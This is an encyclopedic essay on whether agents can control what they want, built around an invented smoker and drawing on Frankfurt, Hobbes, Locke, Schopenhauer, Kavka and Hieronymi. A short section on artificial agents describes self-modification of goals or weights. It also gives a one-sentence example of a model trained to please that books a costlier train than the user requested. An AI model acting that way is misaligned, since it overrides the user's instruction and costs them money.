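# Whether an agent can control what it wants

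## Wanting, wanting to want, and controlling a want

An agent is anything that acts to achieve goals. It has control over its desires if it can change what it wants because it wants the change. People have a good deal of power over what they do, but philosophers have long asked whether they have any comparable power over what they want. The question also arises for economists trying to explain changing tastes and for engineers building programs that can rewrite their own goals.

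Addiction supplies the usual example. In teaching notes from Pomona College on the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, it is a smoker who wants to smoke, because of an addiction to nicotine, and who wishes to be rid of that want. Ruth, an invented smoker of the same kind, started at nineteen. She enjoys the cigarette after lunch, nobody stops her from having it, and she would much rather be someone whom cigarettes leave cold. Everyday talk of self-control runs together four things that come apart in her case:

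- Ruth does what she wants. She wants a cigarette and she smokes one.
- She has a want about her wants, since she wants not to want cigarettes.
- She may or may not succeed in changing the want.
- She may or may not have chosen the standard by which she judges the want a bad one, which in her case is her health.

A person can have each of these without the next.

### What a desire is

A desire is a state of mind that goes with certain ways of acting, feeling and thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desires tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and keeps thinking about tea. Ruth's desire for a cigarette shows itself in the same ways.

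Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes a state a desire. The most widely held view is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe objected with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose nerves make him serve that way. The player has the disposition but does not want to double fault. Other theorists hold that the essential feature is pleasure, the appearance that something is good, or the drawing of attention towards reasons for having it. Others require only that a state have enough of these features together.

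Wanting something does not require feeling an urge for it at the time. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) allowed that a person may want to do something while feeling nothing at the prospect, without knowing they want to, or while also wanting not to. In this sense, Ruth still wants to smoke when she is asleep. Philosophers call such a want a standing desire, and say it is occurrent when it plays some part in her mental life.

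### Orders of desire

A first-order desire is a want about the world or one's own actions. A second-order desire is a want about one's own wants. Frankfurt introduced these terms for a theory of what makes a creature a person, but they are also useful to people who reject it.

Wanting not to smoke is easy to confuse with wanting not to want to smoke. To distinguish them, let W(*p*) stand for "Ruth wants it to be the case that *p*", and let *c* stand for her smoking a cigarette.

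- W(*c*): she wants to smoke. This is a first-order desire.
- W(not *c*): she wants not to smoke. This is also a first-order desire, because it concerns an action.
- W(not W(*c*)): she wants not to want to smoke. This is a second-order desire.

All three are true of Ruth at once. Frankfurt's paper describes a doctor who wants a desire he does not have. He treats drug addicts and wants to want the drug because he thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. But he does not want to take it, and he might even make sure he could not get any. A person can therefore want a desire without having it. The exception is what Frankfurt called a volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Nobody can coherently want this without already having the first-order desire.

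A desire to have or lack another desire is one order higher than that desire, so repeating the step produces third and higher orders. Suppose Ruth begins to suspect that she wants to be free of her craving only because her sister nags her, and she resents the nagging. She now wants to stop wanting to be rid of the craving, which is a third-order desire, W(not W(not W(*c*))). If she then decides that her resentment is just a smoker's excuse, and wants to be rid of the third-order desire too, she has a fourth-order desire. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the series, only the practical limits of common sense and "a saving fatigue".

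The order of a desire depends on what the desire is about, not on how strong, wise or moral it is. Frankfurt noted that people can form their second-order volitions capriciously, and that second-order desires can conflict with one another just as first-order ones do. Many second-order desires are also instrumental, held only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants not to act on an urge to yell at a drunk in the street, mainly for fear of a rock through the window. Ruth's wish to lose her craving is probably instrumental too. The craving leads to smoking and smoking leads to illness, but if cigarettes turned out to be harmless, she might be content to go on wanting them.

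### Resisting a craving and losing it

Ruth craves a cigarette but does not smoke one. She has controlled her action, but she still has the want. Two years later the want itself has changed, and she feels no craving when a colleague offers her a cigarette.

An observer would see Ruth not smoking on both occasions, but she would have reacted differently if her reason for abstaining had disappeared. If a doctor had called on the bad afternoon to say that cigarettes were safe after all, she would have lit one at once. Two years later, she would have been about as interested in the same news as someone who had never smoked.

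In practice, it is harder to tell whether a want has changed. Someone who doesn't feel a desire for a week may still have it as a standing desire, just not an occurrent one. How strongly a desire shows itself also varies with mood and tiredness, even when the person wants the thing no less than before. A craving can also weaken gradually without going away, which is a change in the want, though a smaller one than Ruth hoped for.

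Resisting a craving can satisfy one second-order desire and leave another unsatisfied. Ruth got what she wanted on the bad afternoon if she wanted only to act on her desire to abstain, but not if she wanted to be free of the craving. An agent has second-order control when it can change its wants because it wants them changed. Her success in resisting the craving that afternoon is not evidence for or against her having that control.

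The word "because" matters in that definition. Suppose a bout of flu puts Ruth off tobacco for good. Her wants now agree with her second-order desire, but she did nothing to make them agree. Frankfurt similarly wrote that a person can feel he lacks free will when he realises that the match between the will he has and the will he wants is only "a happy chance". He also described the opposite case, an addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but fails every time. This addict has a strong second-order desire but no second-order control.

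Control over a want could be direct or indirect. Direct control is the power to change a want just by deciding to, as one raises an arm. Ruth would have it if she could end her craving to smoke simply by resolving at breakfast to be free of it. Indirect control is the power to change a want by doing something else that causes the change, such as practice, avoidance or medication. Ruth exercises it if she deliberately weakens her craving by keeping away from the café where she always smoked.

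Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, made much the same distinction about love. He held that people cannot start or stop loving by choosing to, though they can sometimes arrange their lives to make love more or less likely, and that sometimes nothing they do has any effect.

### The standard behind the change

Ruth made the effort because the craving threatened her health, and she cares about her health. Even if she succeeds, she may never have chosen to care about it.

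Frankfurt thought that a person could not choose everything they care about. He argued that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since trivial differences do not count. But then a person must already be able to tell which differences are important before judging the importance of anything. In his view, the only way to stop this regress is to start from what the person already cares about. Someone who suspended every commitment and tried to work out what to care about from a neutral position would have no basis for deciding.

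Philosophers who believe in objective importance will reject a step in this argument, because they hold that some things are worth caring about whatever anyone's attitudes are, and that a person can come to recognise them. Even if they are right, Ruth would have discovered her standard rather than chosen it.

Ruth may have chosen her concern for her health in a more modest sense. Perhaps at thirty she decided to start taking her health seriously because she wanted to see her children grow up. That choice rests on a love for her children that she did not choose. This leads to the regress of control, the argument that controlling a want takes a further want, which the agent would also have to control, and so on. The regress challenges the idea that Ruth chose all her wants. Her craving is still gone, though, and a person can use a standard she did not choose to change a great deal.

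### Preferences and utility functions

Economists and decision theorists mostly work with preferences. A desire can concern a single thing, whereas a preference ranks one option above another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006), Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff add that this ranking is subjective. "Ruth prefers the cigarette to the gum" means that she ranks the cigarette higher, without implying that it is better.

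A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. After lunch, Ruth prefers a cigarette to nicotine gum, and the gum to nothing. Both columns of numbers below represent that ranking.

| Outcome | One utility function | Another |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette | 3 | 100 |
| Nicotine gum | 2 | 5 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. The 100 does not mean that the cigarette gives Ruth twenty times the pleasure of the gum, and it need not refer to pleasure at all. Such a function can represent a ranking only if the ranking is complete, so that Ruth can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if she ranks the cigarette at least as high as the gum and the gum at least as high as nothing, she also ranks the cigarette at least as high as nothing. If she preferred the cigarette to the gum, the gum to nothing, and nothing to the cigarette,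 the cigarette's number would have to be larger than itself.

Decision theorists measure how much Ruth prefers one thing to another by looking at her attitude to gambles. We can keep the values of 3 for the cigarette and 1 for getting nothing. If she is indifferent between the gum for certain and a coin toss between the cigarette and nothing, the gum is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If she would give up the gum only for a gamble with at least a nine-in-ten chance of the cigarette, the gum is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

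The table doesn't represent Ruth's wish to have different preferences. She would prefer to have the reverse ranking, with "nothing" at the top and the cigarette at the bottom. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they should change. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give a similar example of an addict who may "prefer not to prefer smoking". A utility function can represent Ruth's wish only if the outcomes include facts about her wants, so that "no cigarette, with the craving" and "no cigarette, without the craving" get separate numbers.

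### What counts as a goal in an artificial agent

An artificial agent's "goals" may mean any of three things. The first is a written objective, such as a formula for delivery time that a route-planning program tries to minimise. The second is a prompt, an instruction in ordinary words, such as a user's request that a language model book the cheapest train. The third is a set of dispositions left by training, which adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and can produce steady tendencies that nobody wrote down. These goals can conflict. A model prompted to find the cheapest train but trained in a way that left it with a tendency to please may book a more expensive one that the user seemed to like. Whether any of this amounts to desire depends on the theory of desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account on which desire is whatever works together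 with belief to produce action, with no particular feeling required, and a machine might meet that condition. Galen Strawson holds that desire requires consciousness, which is a harder condition to meet. One can discuss a machine's goals, and whether it can change them, without deciding between these views.

### Three questions about control

In *What You (Want to)\* Want*, the essayist Paul Graham (2022) points out that drug addicts sometimes make themselves stop wanting the drug, and that people who want to like classical music or broccoli sometimes succeed. If he is right, agents can sometimes control what they want, and the remaining questions are how such changes happen and how often attempts at them fail.

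A person who controls some desires may not control the higher-order desires about them. Ruth might change her want for cigarettes but have no control over her wish to change it. Graham thinks that for everyone there is some number *n* such that they do not control their *n*th-order desires. He relies on how rare such changes seem to become at each higher level, but rarity alone does not show that a person can't control desires at that level.

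Ruth cannot simply delete the craving from her brain, but a program with access to its own files may be able to rewrite its objective or prompt in a single step, and with enough access it could retrain its own weights. Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes its own goals, instructions, code or trained weights. Such a change would be second-order control only if the agent made it because it wanted different goals. Anyone designing an agent with this kind of control would still have to decide what standard it should use to choose those goals.

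## The saying that one can do what one wills but not will what one wills

Many people doubt that human beings have any control of this kind, and they often quote the saying that a man can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills. Albert Einstein liked the saying and credited it to the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. Thomas Hobbes had made much the same point in 1646, and John Locke took it up later in the century. These philosophers relied on two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that it makes no sense to speak of willing to will, and the second is that every act of will has causes that make it inevitable. Neither argument rules out Ruth losing her craving because she wants to lose it.

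### The origin of the wording

The familiar wording is most likely Einstein's paraphrase. Sloww's *Einstein Quotes on Free Will* gives the German of his "My Credo" alongside several English versions, including one in which a man cannot "determine what he wills" and another in which he cannot "want what he wants". Einstein's German seems to have varied too, as the saying is worded slightly differently in a remark about lighting his pipe that Goodreads attributes to him without giving a source. He also asks there what lies behind the act of willing to light the pipe, and whether it could be another act of willing.

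The sentence closest to this saying in Schopenhauer's essay on free will, which Sloww's *Willing will* quotes in translation, makes the narrower claim that you can do what you will, but at any given moment "you can will only one definite thing". This leaves open what you will want next year, and whether your present wishes will have helped to bring that about. Einstein's version sounds more like a permanent inability to choose what you want. He found it consoling because it kept him from taking himself and other people too seriously.

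### Hobbes and the "absurd speech"

Hobbes argued about free will with John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry, first in conversation in Paris and then in writing. *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury, Volume 05* contains both sides of the argument. The two men agreed that people are free to do what they will, but disagreed about whether people are also free to will.

Bramhall opened by arguing that either he was free to write his discourse, in which case he had won the argument, or he was not, in which case nobody should blame him for it. Hobbes replied that a man is free to write if he can write when he wills to and refrain when he wills to refrain. A man can have this freedom even if earlier causes made his will to write inevitable. Hobbes therefore accepted that he could do a thing if he willed, but he called "I can will if I will" an "absurd speech".

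Hobbes's reason lies partly in what he meant by the will. Pomona College's *Bramhall and Hobbes on Free Will* (2025) explains that for Hobbes the will is the last appetite before an action, and that liberty means that nothing prevents a person from doing what they have a will to do. Since willing is not an action, this definition of liberty cannot apply to it. Hobbes also compared the will to hunger, because a hungry man can choose whether to eat but not whether to be hungry. If someone insisted that the man had determined his own will, Hobbes would ask what had determined him to determine it that way.

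The comparison with hunger only partly helps Hobbes, because it counts against direct control of an appetite but supports indirect control. Nobody can become hungry just by deciding to, yet anyone can skip lunch to have an appetite at dinner. Hobbes had asked whether a man's will depends on his will or on "any thing else in his own power", and skipping lunch is in his power.

Bramhall thought that freedom to act was worthless without freedom to will. If the will has no power over itself, he wrote, the agent is no more free than a staff in a man's hand. He also asked why we give people reasons and plead with them if their wills are not in their power. Hobbes answered that we do it "to make them have the will they have not". His reply to Bramhall was an example. Hobbes said a nobleman's request, his own civility towards Bramhall and perhaps some thoughts of his own had together been enough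 to give him the will to write it. But if other people's requests can help to cause a will, it is hard to see why a person's own wish could never do so.

Bramhall also argued that deliberation is pointless if causes have already settled the outcome, just as a condemned man cannot deliberate about whether to be executed. Hobbes pointed out that other people carry out the execution. People can deliberate about what they themselves will do, as long as they do not know the outcome.

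### Locke and the power to suspend a desire

Locke agreed with Hobbes that freedom is a power to act. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, first published at the end of 1689, he wrote that a person is free to do something if they can do it when they will to do it and refrain when they will to refrain. He imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with a person he longs to see. The man wakes and gladly stays, unaware that the door is locked, so he stays voluntarily but is not free to leave. Locke thought that asking whether the will itself is free was like asking whether a man's sleep is swift or his virtue square, because freedom and the will are both powers, and powers belong to people rather than to other powers.

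Locke was equally impatient with the question whether a man can will what he wills. He wrote that anyone who takes it seriously must suppose that one will determines the acts of another, and that a further will determines that one, without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, most commentators think Locke's answer was no. Samuel Rickless and Don Garrett think it was a trivial yes. On their reading, willing to will something is the same as willing it, so the question is like asking whether a man can steal what he steals. Neither answer would help Ruth much, because she wants to know whether she could come to want something different.

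From the second edition onwards, Locke also distinguished willing from desiring. A man with gout may desire relief from the pain in his feet but will to go without it, because he thinks the pain would move elsewhere and damage his health. A person may therefore control what they will without controlling what they desire.

Locke added the power to suspend a desire in the same edition of the *Essay*, after a complaint from his friend William Molyneux. He had originally held that the will follows whatever appears to be the greater good. Molyneux objected that this made every sin a mistake of the understanding, and that it seemed harsh to damn a man for understanding no better than he did.

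Locke's revised account starts from "uneasiness", his word for any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind. Lacking something makes a person uneasy, and the uneasiness moves them to act to remove it. When they feel several uneasinesses at once, the most pressing one that they think they can remove usually determines what they do. A drunkard may know that drink is ruining his health and finances, but his thirst and the thought of missing his companions still move him to go to the tavern.

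But Locke held that the most pressing uneasiness need not determine what a person does, because in most cases the mind has a power to "suspend the execution and satisfaction of any of its desires". While holding a desire back, a person can examine its object from all sides, weigh it against other things, and ask whether it is really part of their happiness. Locke thought a person who gives in too hastily can justly be punished because they failed to use this power.

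Suspending a desire, like resisting a craving, does not remove it. But Locke thought that people could affect their tastes over time, since he wrote that a man who chooses badly "has vitiated his own Palate".

Critics have questioned whether this power of suspension fits the rest of Locke's account. Locke had argued that once an action is proposed to a man, he cannot avoid willing one way or the other, because whether or not the action happens, he must have willed that outcome. Leibniz replied that an action can fail to happen without anybody deciding against it, as when the judges of the Areopagus in Athens adjourned a difficult case for a hundred years. Locke seems to concede the point by allowing that people can suspend their choices.

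In the fifth edition, Locke limited his claim to actions proposed "as presently to be done". Rickless thinks Locke may also have meant only activities already under way, such as walking, which a person must will either to continue or to stop. On that reading, Ruth can put off deciding about a cigarette she has not lit, but not about one she is already smoking. These restrictions remove the contradiction, but they also make the original claim much narrower.

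Vere Chappell found another inconsistency in Locke. If people can suspend their desires, they are sometimes free in what they will, which Locke had apparently denied. Rickless and Garrett can answer that he never denied it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats suspension as one half of the freedom to will, the half that consists in the power not to will something if one wills not to will it. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the view that the answer is trivially yes. If willing not to will something just means not willing it, a person who has never thought about the matter does it too, whereas Locke was describing an effort that people can make and often fail to make.

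Another question is what makes a person suspend a desire. Suppose Ruth stops to think on Tuesday but not on Monday. If she does so because her health worries her more on Tuesday, another uneasiness has proved stronger than her craving. If nothing explains the difference, it is hard to see how the suspension was under her control. Locke could probably have accepted the first answer, since his definition of freedom does not require an uncaused will.

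### Schopenhauer's prize essay

Schopenhauer made the causes of willing his main subject. In April 1837, he read in a literary journal from Halle about a Norwegian learned society's prize competition on whether self-consciousness can prove the freedom of the human will (Janaway 2009, *Introduction*). Schopenhauer argued that it cannot, and he won the prize in 1839. Konstantin Kolenda later translated the winning work as *Essay on the Freedom of the Will* (1960).

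Schopenhauer thought that when people look inward, they find that they can do what they will. If they will to go left, they go left. He accepted this as entirely true, but it doesn't settle the question of whether they could have willed anything else, because it concerns what happens after they have willed something. Brinbacher (1994) credits Schopenhauer with separating several meanings of freedom that Kant had mixed together, which cleared away a number of false problems.

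*Necessity, responsibility and character* (Janaway, 2012) quotes Schopenhauer's best-known example in full. A man stands in the street at six o'clock, when his working day is over. He tells himself that he could go for a walk, visit his club, climb the tower to watch the sunset, go to the theatre, call on a friend, or run out of the gate into the wide world and never come back. He thinks that all this is up to him, but that he is going home to his wife just as freely. Schopenhauer compares him to water that says it could make high waves, rush downhill, leap into the air as a fountain or boil away, but is choosing to stay calm in a pond. Water can do each of these things only when the right causes are present, and Schopenhauer thought the same was true of the man.

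He anticipated that the man might overhear him and go to the theatre just to prove him wrong. In that case, the wish to contradict him would be the cause. It would be strong enough to get the man to the theatre, but not to make him leave home for ever.

The comparison leaves out that the man, unlike the water, has thoughts about his evening that help cause what happens in it. If he suspects at breakfast that he will be too tired to want to go out, he can buy a theatre ticket and promise to meet a friend there, so that by six o'clock he does want to go. Schopenhauer acknowledged that human beings can act on thoughts about things that are not in front of them, and he said this gives them a "relative" freedom that animals lack. He insisted only that such thoughts are causes like any others.

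If somebody asks a man what his willing depends on, he will answer that it depends only on himself, and that he can will what he wills. Schopenhauer said that the man is then talking about a "willing of his willing", which is like talking about the self of his self. Being free ordinarily means acting in accordance with one's will. If we apply this to the will itself, we have to ask whether a person can will their volitions, then whether they can will what they will to will, and so on indefinitely. Schopenhauer concluded that this idea of freedom does not work for willing. He replaced it with another, on which a free act of will would be one that did not follow necessarily from anything.

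### Two separate arguments

Hobbes, Locke and Schopenhauer all used some version of the regress argument:

1. A person is free to do something if they can do it when they will to do it.
2. So a person is free to will something if they can will it when they will to will it.
3. Willing to will something is either the same as willing it or a separate act of will.
4. If it is the same, then people are free to will whatever they already will, which is true but empty.
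5. If it is separate, then the person must also be free in that further act, which requires another act behind it, and so on without end.
6. So nobody is free to will in any sense worth having.

The causal argument is the one that Schopenhauer used to answer his revised question:

1. Every event has a sufficient cause, which is a cause from which it follows necessarily.
2. Every act of will is an event.
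3. So every act of will follows necessarily from a cause.
4. An act of will is free only if it does not follow necessarily from anything.
5. So no act of will is free.

Janaway finds two defences in Schopenhauer of the causal argument's opening premise. One is Kant's claim that we can know, before any experience, that every event in the world of experience has a cause. The other is that there is no visible break in nature between the physical causes that move stones, the stimuli that move plants, and the motives that move animals and people. Human motives are only harder to trace, because a belief someone formed ten years ago may help cause what they do today.

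Either argument could fail without affecting the other. If some acts of will happen by chance, the causal argument is unsound, but the regress argument is just as strong, since chance does not help anyone complete an endless series of acts of will. The regress argument fails at its fifth step if a person can control one want by means of another that they did not control. That would not affect the causal argument, since both wants could have sufficient causes. The fifth step does look doubtful, since a wish that Ruth never chose could still rid her of her craving. This example does not settle how far up such control could go.

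The causal argument does not rule out a wish being among the causes of a want. Suppose a leaflet about lung disease makes Ruth wish to be free of her craving. The wish makes her avoid her usual café, and after some months the craving fades. Even if each event follows necessarily from the ones before it, back to the printing of the leaflet, Ruth has still exercised second-order control.

If sufficient causes ruled out control over wants, they would also rule out control over actions, because an action such as Ruth raising her arm has causes too. But Hobbes and Schopenhauer agreed that people can do what they will, even though both thought that every event has a sufficient cause.

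### The claim that character never changes

Schopenhauer needed another premise to reach his stronger conclusion. He held that every action results from a motive acting on a person's character, and that this character is inborn and constant throughout life. If he was right, wishing to be different could never change how a person responds to motives. As an example, he said he could give all his money to the poor if he willed to, but he could not will it, because the opposing motives were too strong for someone like him. If he had a saint's character, he could will it, but then he could not help willing it.

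Schopenhauer gave several reasons for this view of character. He wrote that two children with exactly the same upbringing and surroundings show fundamentally different characters, which they keep into old age. He believed that the basic features of character are hereditary. In his view, virtues adopted on reflection would be a kind of pretence that nobody could rely on under pressure. He also doubted that outside influences or teaching could explain the difference between a good emperor such as Titus and a wicked one such as Nero.

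He made two objections to the reply that circumstances form character. If they did, character would appear very late in life, but we can already recognise it in children. Nobody would be responsible for their character either, because circumstances are outside our power.

The example of the children is the most persuasive of these points, but it supports only part of his claim. It suggests that some differences between people are inborn, but an inborn trait may still change later, as hereditary hair colour does when hair goes grey. His objection about timing works only against the view that circumstances alone shape a person. A child may be born timid and become less so through years of practice. As for reflection, a person who begins by forcing themselves to be generous may eventually no longer have to, and it is then hard to see what they are pretending. Evidence that people's desires change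 over their lives is also relevant to his claim.

Schopenhauer protected his view from much of this evidence by the way he stated it. He said that a man will always act as he did before if the circumstances are completely equal, and he included the man's correct knowledge of the circumstances in that condition. But nobody is ever in exactly the same situation twice with exactly the same knowledge. If a miser becomes generous at sixty, Schopenhauer can say that the miser has learned something and that his character has not changed. Hardly any observation could then count against the claim, so ordinary observation also gives it little support.

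Schopenhauer's objection about responsibility also applies to his own position, because people do not choose their inborn characters any more than they choose their upbringing. He tried to deal with this by borrowing Kant's idea of an "intelligible character", a self that lies outside time and experience and is the real source of what a person does. Janaway argues that Schopenhauer may not have needed this idea, and that within his philosophy such a character cannot coherently belong to an individual. The individual would then have no freedom of will. The objection about responsibility also assumes that people have no power over any of the circumstances that shape them, though Ruth can decide which cafés she visits.

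Many of a person's wants could change even if their character were fixed. Schopenhauer said that character settles the goals a person strives for, while the means they choose depend on their circumstances and how they understand those circumstances. Smoking is probably not one of Ruth's basic goals. She may smoke because it calms her, and if she found that walking calmed her better, she might lose interest in cigarettes without any change in her character. Schopenhauer's premise would, however, rule out a change in what she ultimately cares about.

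## Whether a desire can be formed or dropped by deciding to

Even if people can change what they care about, they may not be able to do it just by deciding to. Ruth can decide at breakfast to stop wanting cigarettes, but she will probably still want one after lunch. Some other creature could succeed if Ruth fails only because of the way humans are made, but not if the concept of desire rules it out. Most of the philosophical work on this question concerns belief, and only some of it applies to desire.

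### Three kinds of voluntary control

The philosopher William Alston distinguished three kinds of voluntary control and argued that people have too little of any of them over their beliefs to have duties about what to believe. A Harvard course handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), gives an example of each. People have basic control over what they can just do, such as raising an arm; immediate but non-basic control over what they can do right away by doing something else, such as opening a door; and long-range control over what they can achieve only by repeated efforts over a long time, such as losing weight. Direct control over a want would be basic control, and indirect control covers the other two kinds.

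Hunger and sleeplessness are outside basic control, but people can often do something about them within the hour. A candidate who gets hungry during an exam can eat a banana, and someone who can't sleep can get up and read something dull. But eating removes hunger only by satisfying it. Ruth could likewise get rid of her craving for an hour at any time by smoking, but that wouldn't solve her problem.

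Some desires change faster because they depend on what a person believes about the thing desired. A man who wants a glass of milk stops wanting it when he smells that the milk has gone off. People can use this to get rid of a desire. If Ruth wishes she did not want the last slice of cake, she can drop it on the floor so that it no longer appeals to her.

Long-range control includes the habits, treatments and changes of surroundings that people use to quit smoking. Alston assumed that an effort counts as control only if it usually succeeds. By that standard, a smoker who has a one-in-ten chance of losing her craving each time she tries only influences it, even if she eventually loses it.

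The handout criticises Alston for conflating the distinction between quick and slow control with the distinction between causing a result and doing things that are part of it. Writing a dissertation takes years, but the work done in those years is part of writing it, whereas dieting only causes weight loss. Changing a desire is usually like dieting. Avoiding her café may cause Ruth's craving to fade, but she could also avoid it for years without any effect.

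Another of the handout's criticisms is that someone might be able to give up a belief without being able to believe the opposite. The same applies to desire. Ruth doesn't need to loathe cigarettes and would be content to feel indifferent to them. Even if nobody could come to loathe something by deciding to, somebody might still be able to stop liking it that way.

### Blushing at will and believing at will

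People cannot stop being hungry by deciding to, but nothing in the idea of hunger seems to require this. One can imagine an animal that switches off its appetite when there is no food around. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought blushing was similar, since people cannot blush at will but can easily imagine being able to.

Williams thought belief was different because it aims at truth. He argued that nobody could regard a state as one of their beliefs while knowing they had produced it without caring whether it was true. Jonathan Bennett replied with an imaginary community, Credam, whose members can make themselves believe something because the belief would be good to have. They then forget how they came by it, so it seems to them an ordinary belief. Bennett still thought Williams's conclusion was right and that only the argument had failed. Some philosophers also reject the conclusion.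 Steup (2017) argues in *Believing intentionally* that people with reasons on both sides of a question sometimes come to hold an attitude because they have decided to.

Williams's argument is even harder to apply to desire. People often want things while thinking that those things have little merit. If Ruth discovered that she had given herself a desire to collect spoons without caring whether spoons were worth collecting, she could still regard it as a desire. An argument that desiring at will is impossible would therefore have to rely on something other than truth. Shemmer (2004), in *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason*, maintains that most philosophers assume it is impossible but have little to support that assumption.

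### A prize for wanting something unpleasant

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) raises a similar question about intention. In this thought experiment, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and the billionaire pays in the morning. The winner can then decide not to drink the toxin.

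Winning the money is harder than it looks. A person who plans to take the money and pour the toxin away does not intend to drink it. They also know that by the afternoon they will either have the money or not, and that drinking the toxin won't change this. The contract forbids hypnosis and the creation of other reasons to drink, such as promising a friend or hiring a killer to shoot them if they don't. Kavka concluded that intentions are "only partly volitional". Reasons for action constrain what people can intend, much as evidence constrains what they can believe.

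Now suppose the billionaire rewards wanting rather than intending. Ruth will win the prize if, at midnight, she wants to drink a glass of foul-tasting herbal tonic at noon the next day, whether or not she then drinks it. In one respect this is easier than Kavka's task, because Ruth can want to drink the tonic while planning not to, just as she can want a cigarette she has resolved not to smoke. Nobody can intend to drink something while planning to pour it away.

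She still seems unable to win just by trying. The offer will make her want the money, so she will want to want the tonic. She is then like Frankfurt's doctor, who wanted to crave a drug but did not crave it. If the billionaire paid her for drinking the tonic, she would want to drink it as a means to the money. But drinking it at noon earns her nothing, because by then she has already won or lost.

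The money does give Ruth a reason to do anything that would make her want the tonic. She could eat salted peanuts and drink nothing all evening, hoping that by midnight any liquid would appeal to her. She could also look into what the tonic does, and might find that it relieves her cough. If the rules allowed either method, she might win.

The essay *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* describes a popular explanation of Kavka's puzzle, that a reason to intend an action must be a reason to do it. The million dollars is not a reason to drink the toxin, so it is the wrong kind of reason to intend to drink it. The same explanation seems to fit Ruth's case. The tonic's effect on her cough is a reason to want to drink it, but the prize is only a reason to have that desire.

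### Answering a question and acting on oneself

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, gives a fuller account of why incentives of this sort fail. To believe that the butler committed the murder is to have answered the question of whether he did it, and anyone who believes it can be challenged to say what shows that he did. The butler's wish for revenge bears on whether he did it, and Hieronymi calls it a constitutive reason for the belief. If believing him guilty would save one's life, that fact bears only on whether the belief would be good to have, and Hieronymi calls it an extrinsic reason.

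On this account, people control their beliefs in two ways. They exercise evaluative control when they change their answer to the question a belief concerns. A traveller who expects a forty-five-minute drive to the airport reconsiders when she learns that she must leave at rush hour. Changing her answer changes her belief, with no further step. People exercise managerial control when they act on their own minds as they might act on a car or a coffee cup. A man kept awake by worry about friends driving home through a storm can telephone them. His wish to sleep is a reason to call, but his only reason to believe they are safe is that they answer.

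Extrinsic reasons cannot work through evaluative control. Someone convinced that a belief would be good to have has not thereby settled whether it is true. They may form an intention to bring themselves to believe it, but they then have to carry that intention out. Hieronymi argues that the same goes for intentions. A government may think that intending to retaliate would deter an attack without thinking that retaliation would be right. It could then bring itself to intend retaliation by rigging its bombs to explode on its own soil unless it launches them at the attacker.

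Sometimes a reason for having an intention is also a reason to act. Hieronymi gives the example of an employee whose boss cares only that she intends to finish a job by evening. She can decide to do the job in order to have the intention. The timing in Kavka's case prevents this, because the intention is no longer useful by the time the toxin is due to be drunk. Ruth's prize has the same timing, but if it had been for wanting the tonic while she drank it, she might have started drinking it for the money and so come to want it as a means to the prize.

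The number of steps makes no difference to Hieronymi's argument. Cooking dinner takes many steps and is entirely voluntary. Making dinner appear just by deciding to would be easier but no more voluntary. The people of Credam bring themselves to believe things in a single step, but they are still acting on themselves. They take that step because the belief would be useful, and they must answer for its truth only once they have it. Alston's classification misses this difference because it depends largely on how quickly and simply a person can bring something about.

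If Hieronymi is right about belief and the argument extends to desire, nobody could want something at will in the strict sense. But Ruth could still have direct control over her craving. With a knack like that of the people of Credam, she could end it just by deciding to. Hieronymi would describe this as managing herself in one step, but Ruth would still be delighted to lose the craving. The only evidence that people lack this knack comes from observing them.

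### Appetites and desires held for reasons

Hieronymi applies the two kinds of control only to belief and intention. To extend the account to desire, one would have to show that a desire also embodies an answer to a question, such as whether there is anything to be said for drinking the tonic.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, supports this for many desires. He holds that when someone wants something, some feature of it usually seems to them to be a reason. When he wants a second piece of chocolate cake, its taste strikes him as a reason to eat it. He contrasts this with a bare urge, such as that of an addict who feels driven to take a drug but sees nothing in favour of taking it, which he thinks is possible but unusual.

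Scanlon's examples also show how desire differs from belief. He imagines a teacher who wants to keep a pupil out of the school play because her father, a hated rival, would enjoy seeing her in it. The teacher judges that this is no reason at all, but the father's pleasure still strikes him as one. Conversely, Scanlon accepts that the health benefits of exercise give him a reason to do it, yet he has no desire to exercise. A person can easily judge that something is worth doing without wanting to do it, whereas on Hieronymi's account nobody can answer yes to the question whether something is true without believing it.

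Evaluative control therefore extends to desire only in a weaker form. A change of judgement often changes a desire, but not always. Suppose Ruth wants to see a film because a favourite actor is in it. If she learns that he is not, she will probably lose interest without any effort. But if she merely decides that she ought to prefer serious films, her taste may not change.

Thirst, sleepiness and nicotine withdrawal are harder to fit into the account. Ruth can explain her thirst by mentioning the peanuts, but they are its cause, not her reason for it. No argument about the merits of water would make her less thirsty. A thirsty person may still have reasons for wanting one drink over another, so a single episode of wanting can include both an appetite and a desire that responds to reasons. Ruth's craving is probably such a mixture. Learning that smoking does not calm her might weaken it, but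 she would still go through withdrawal.

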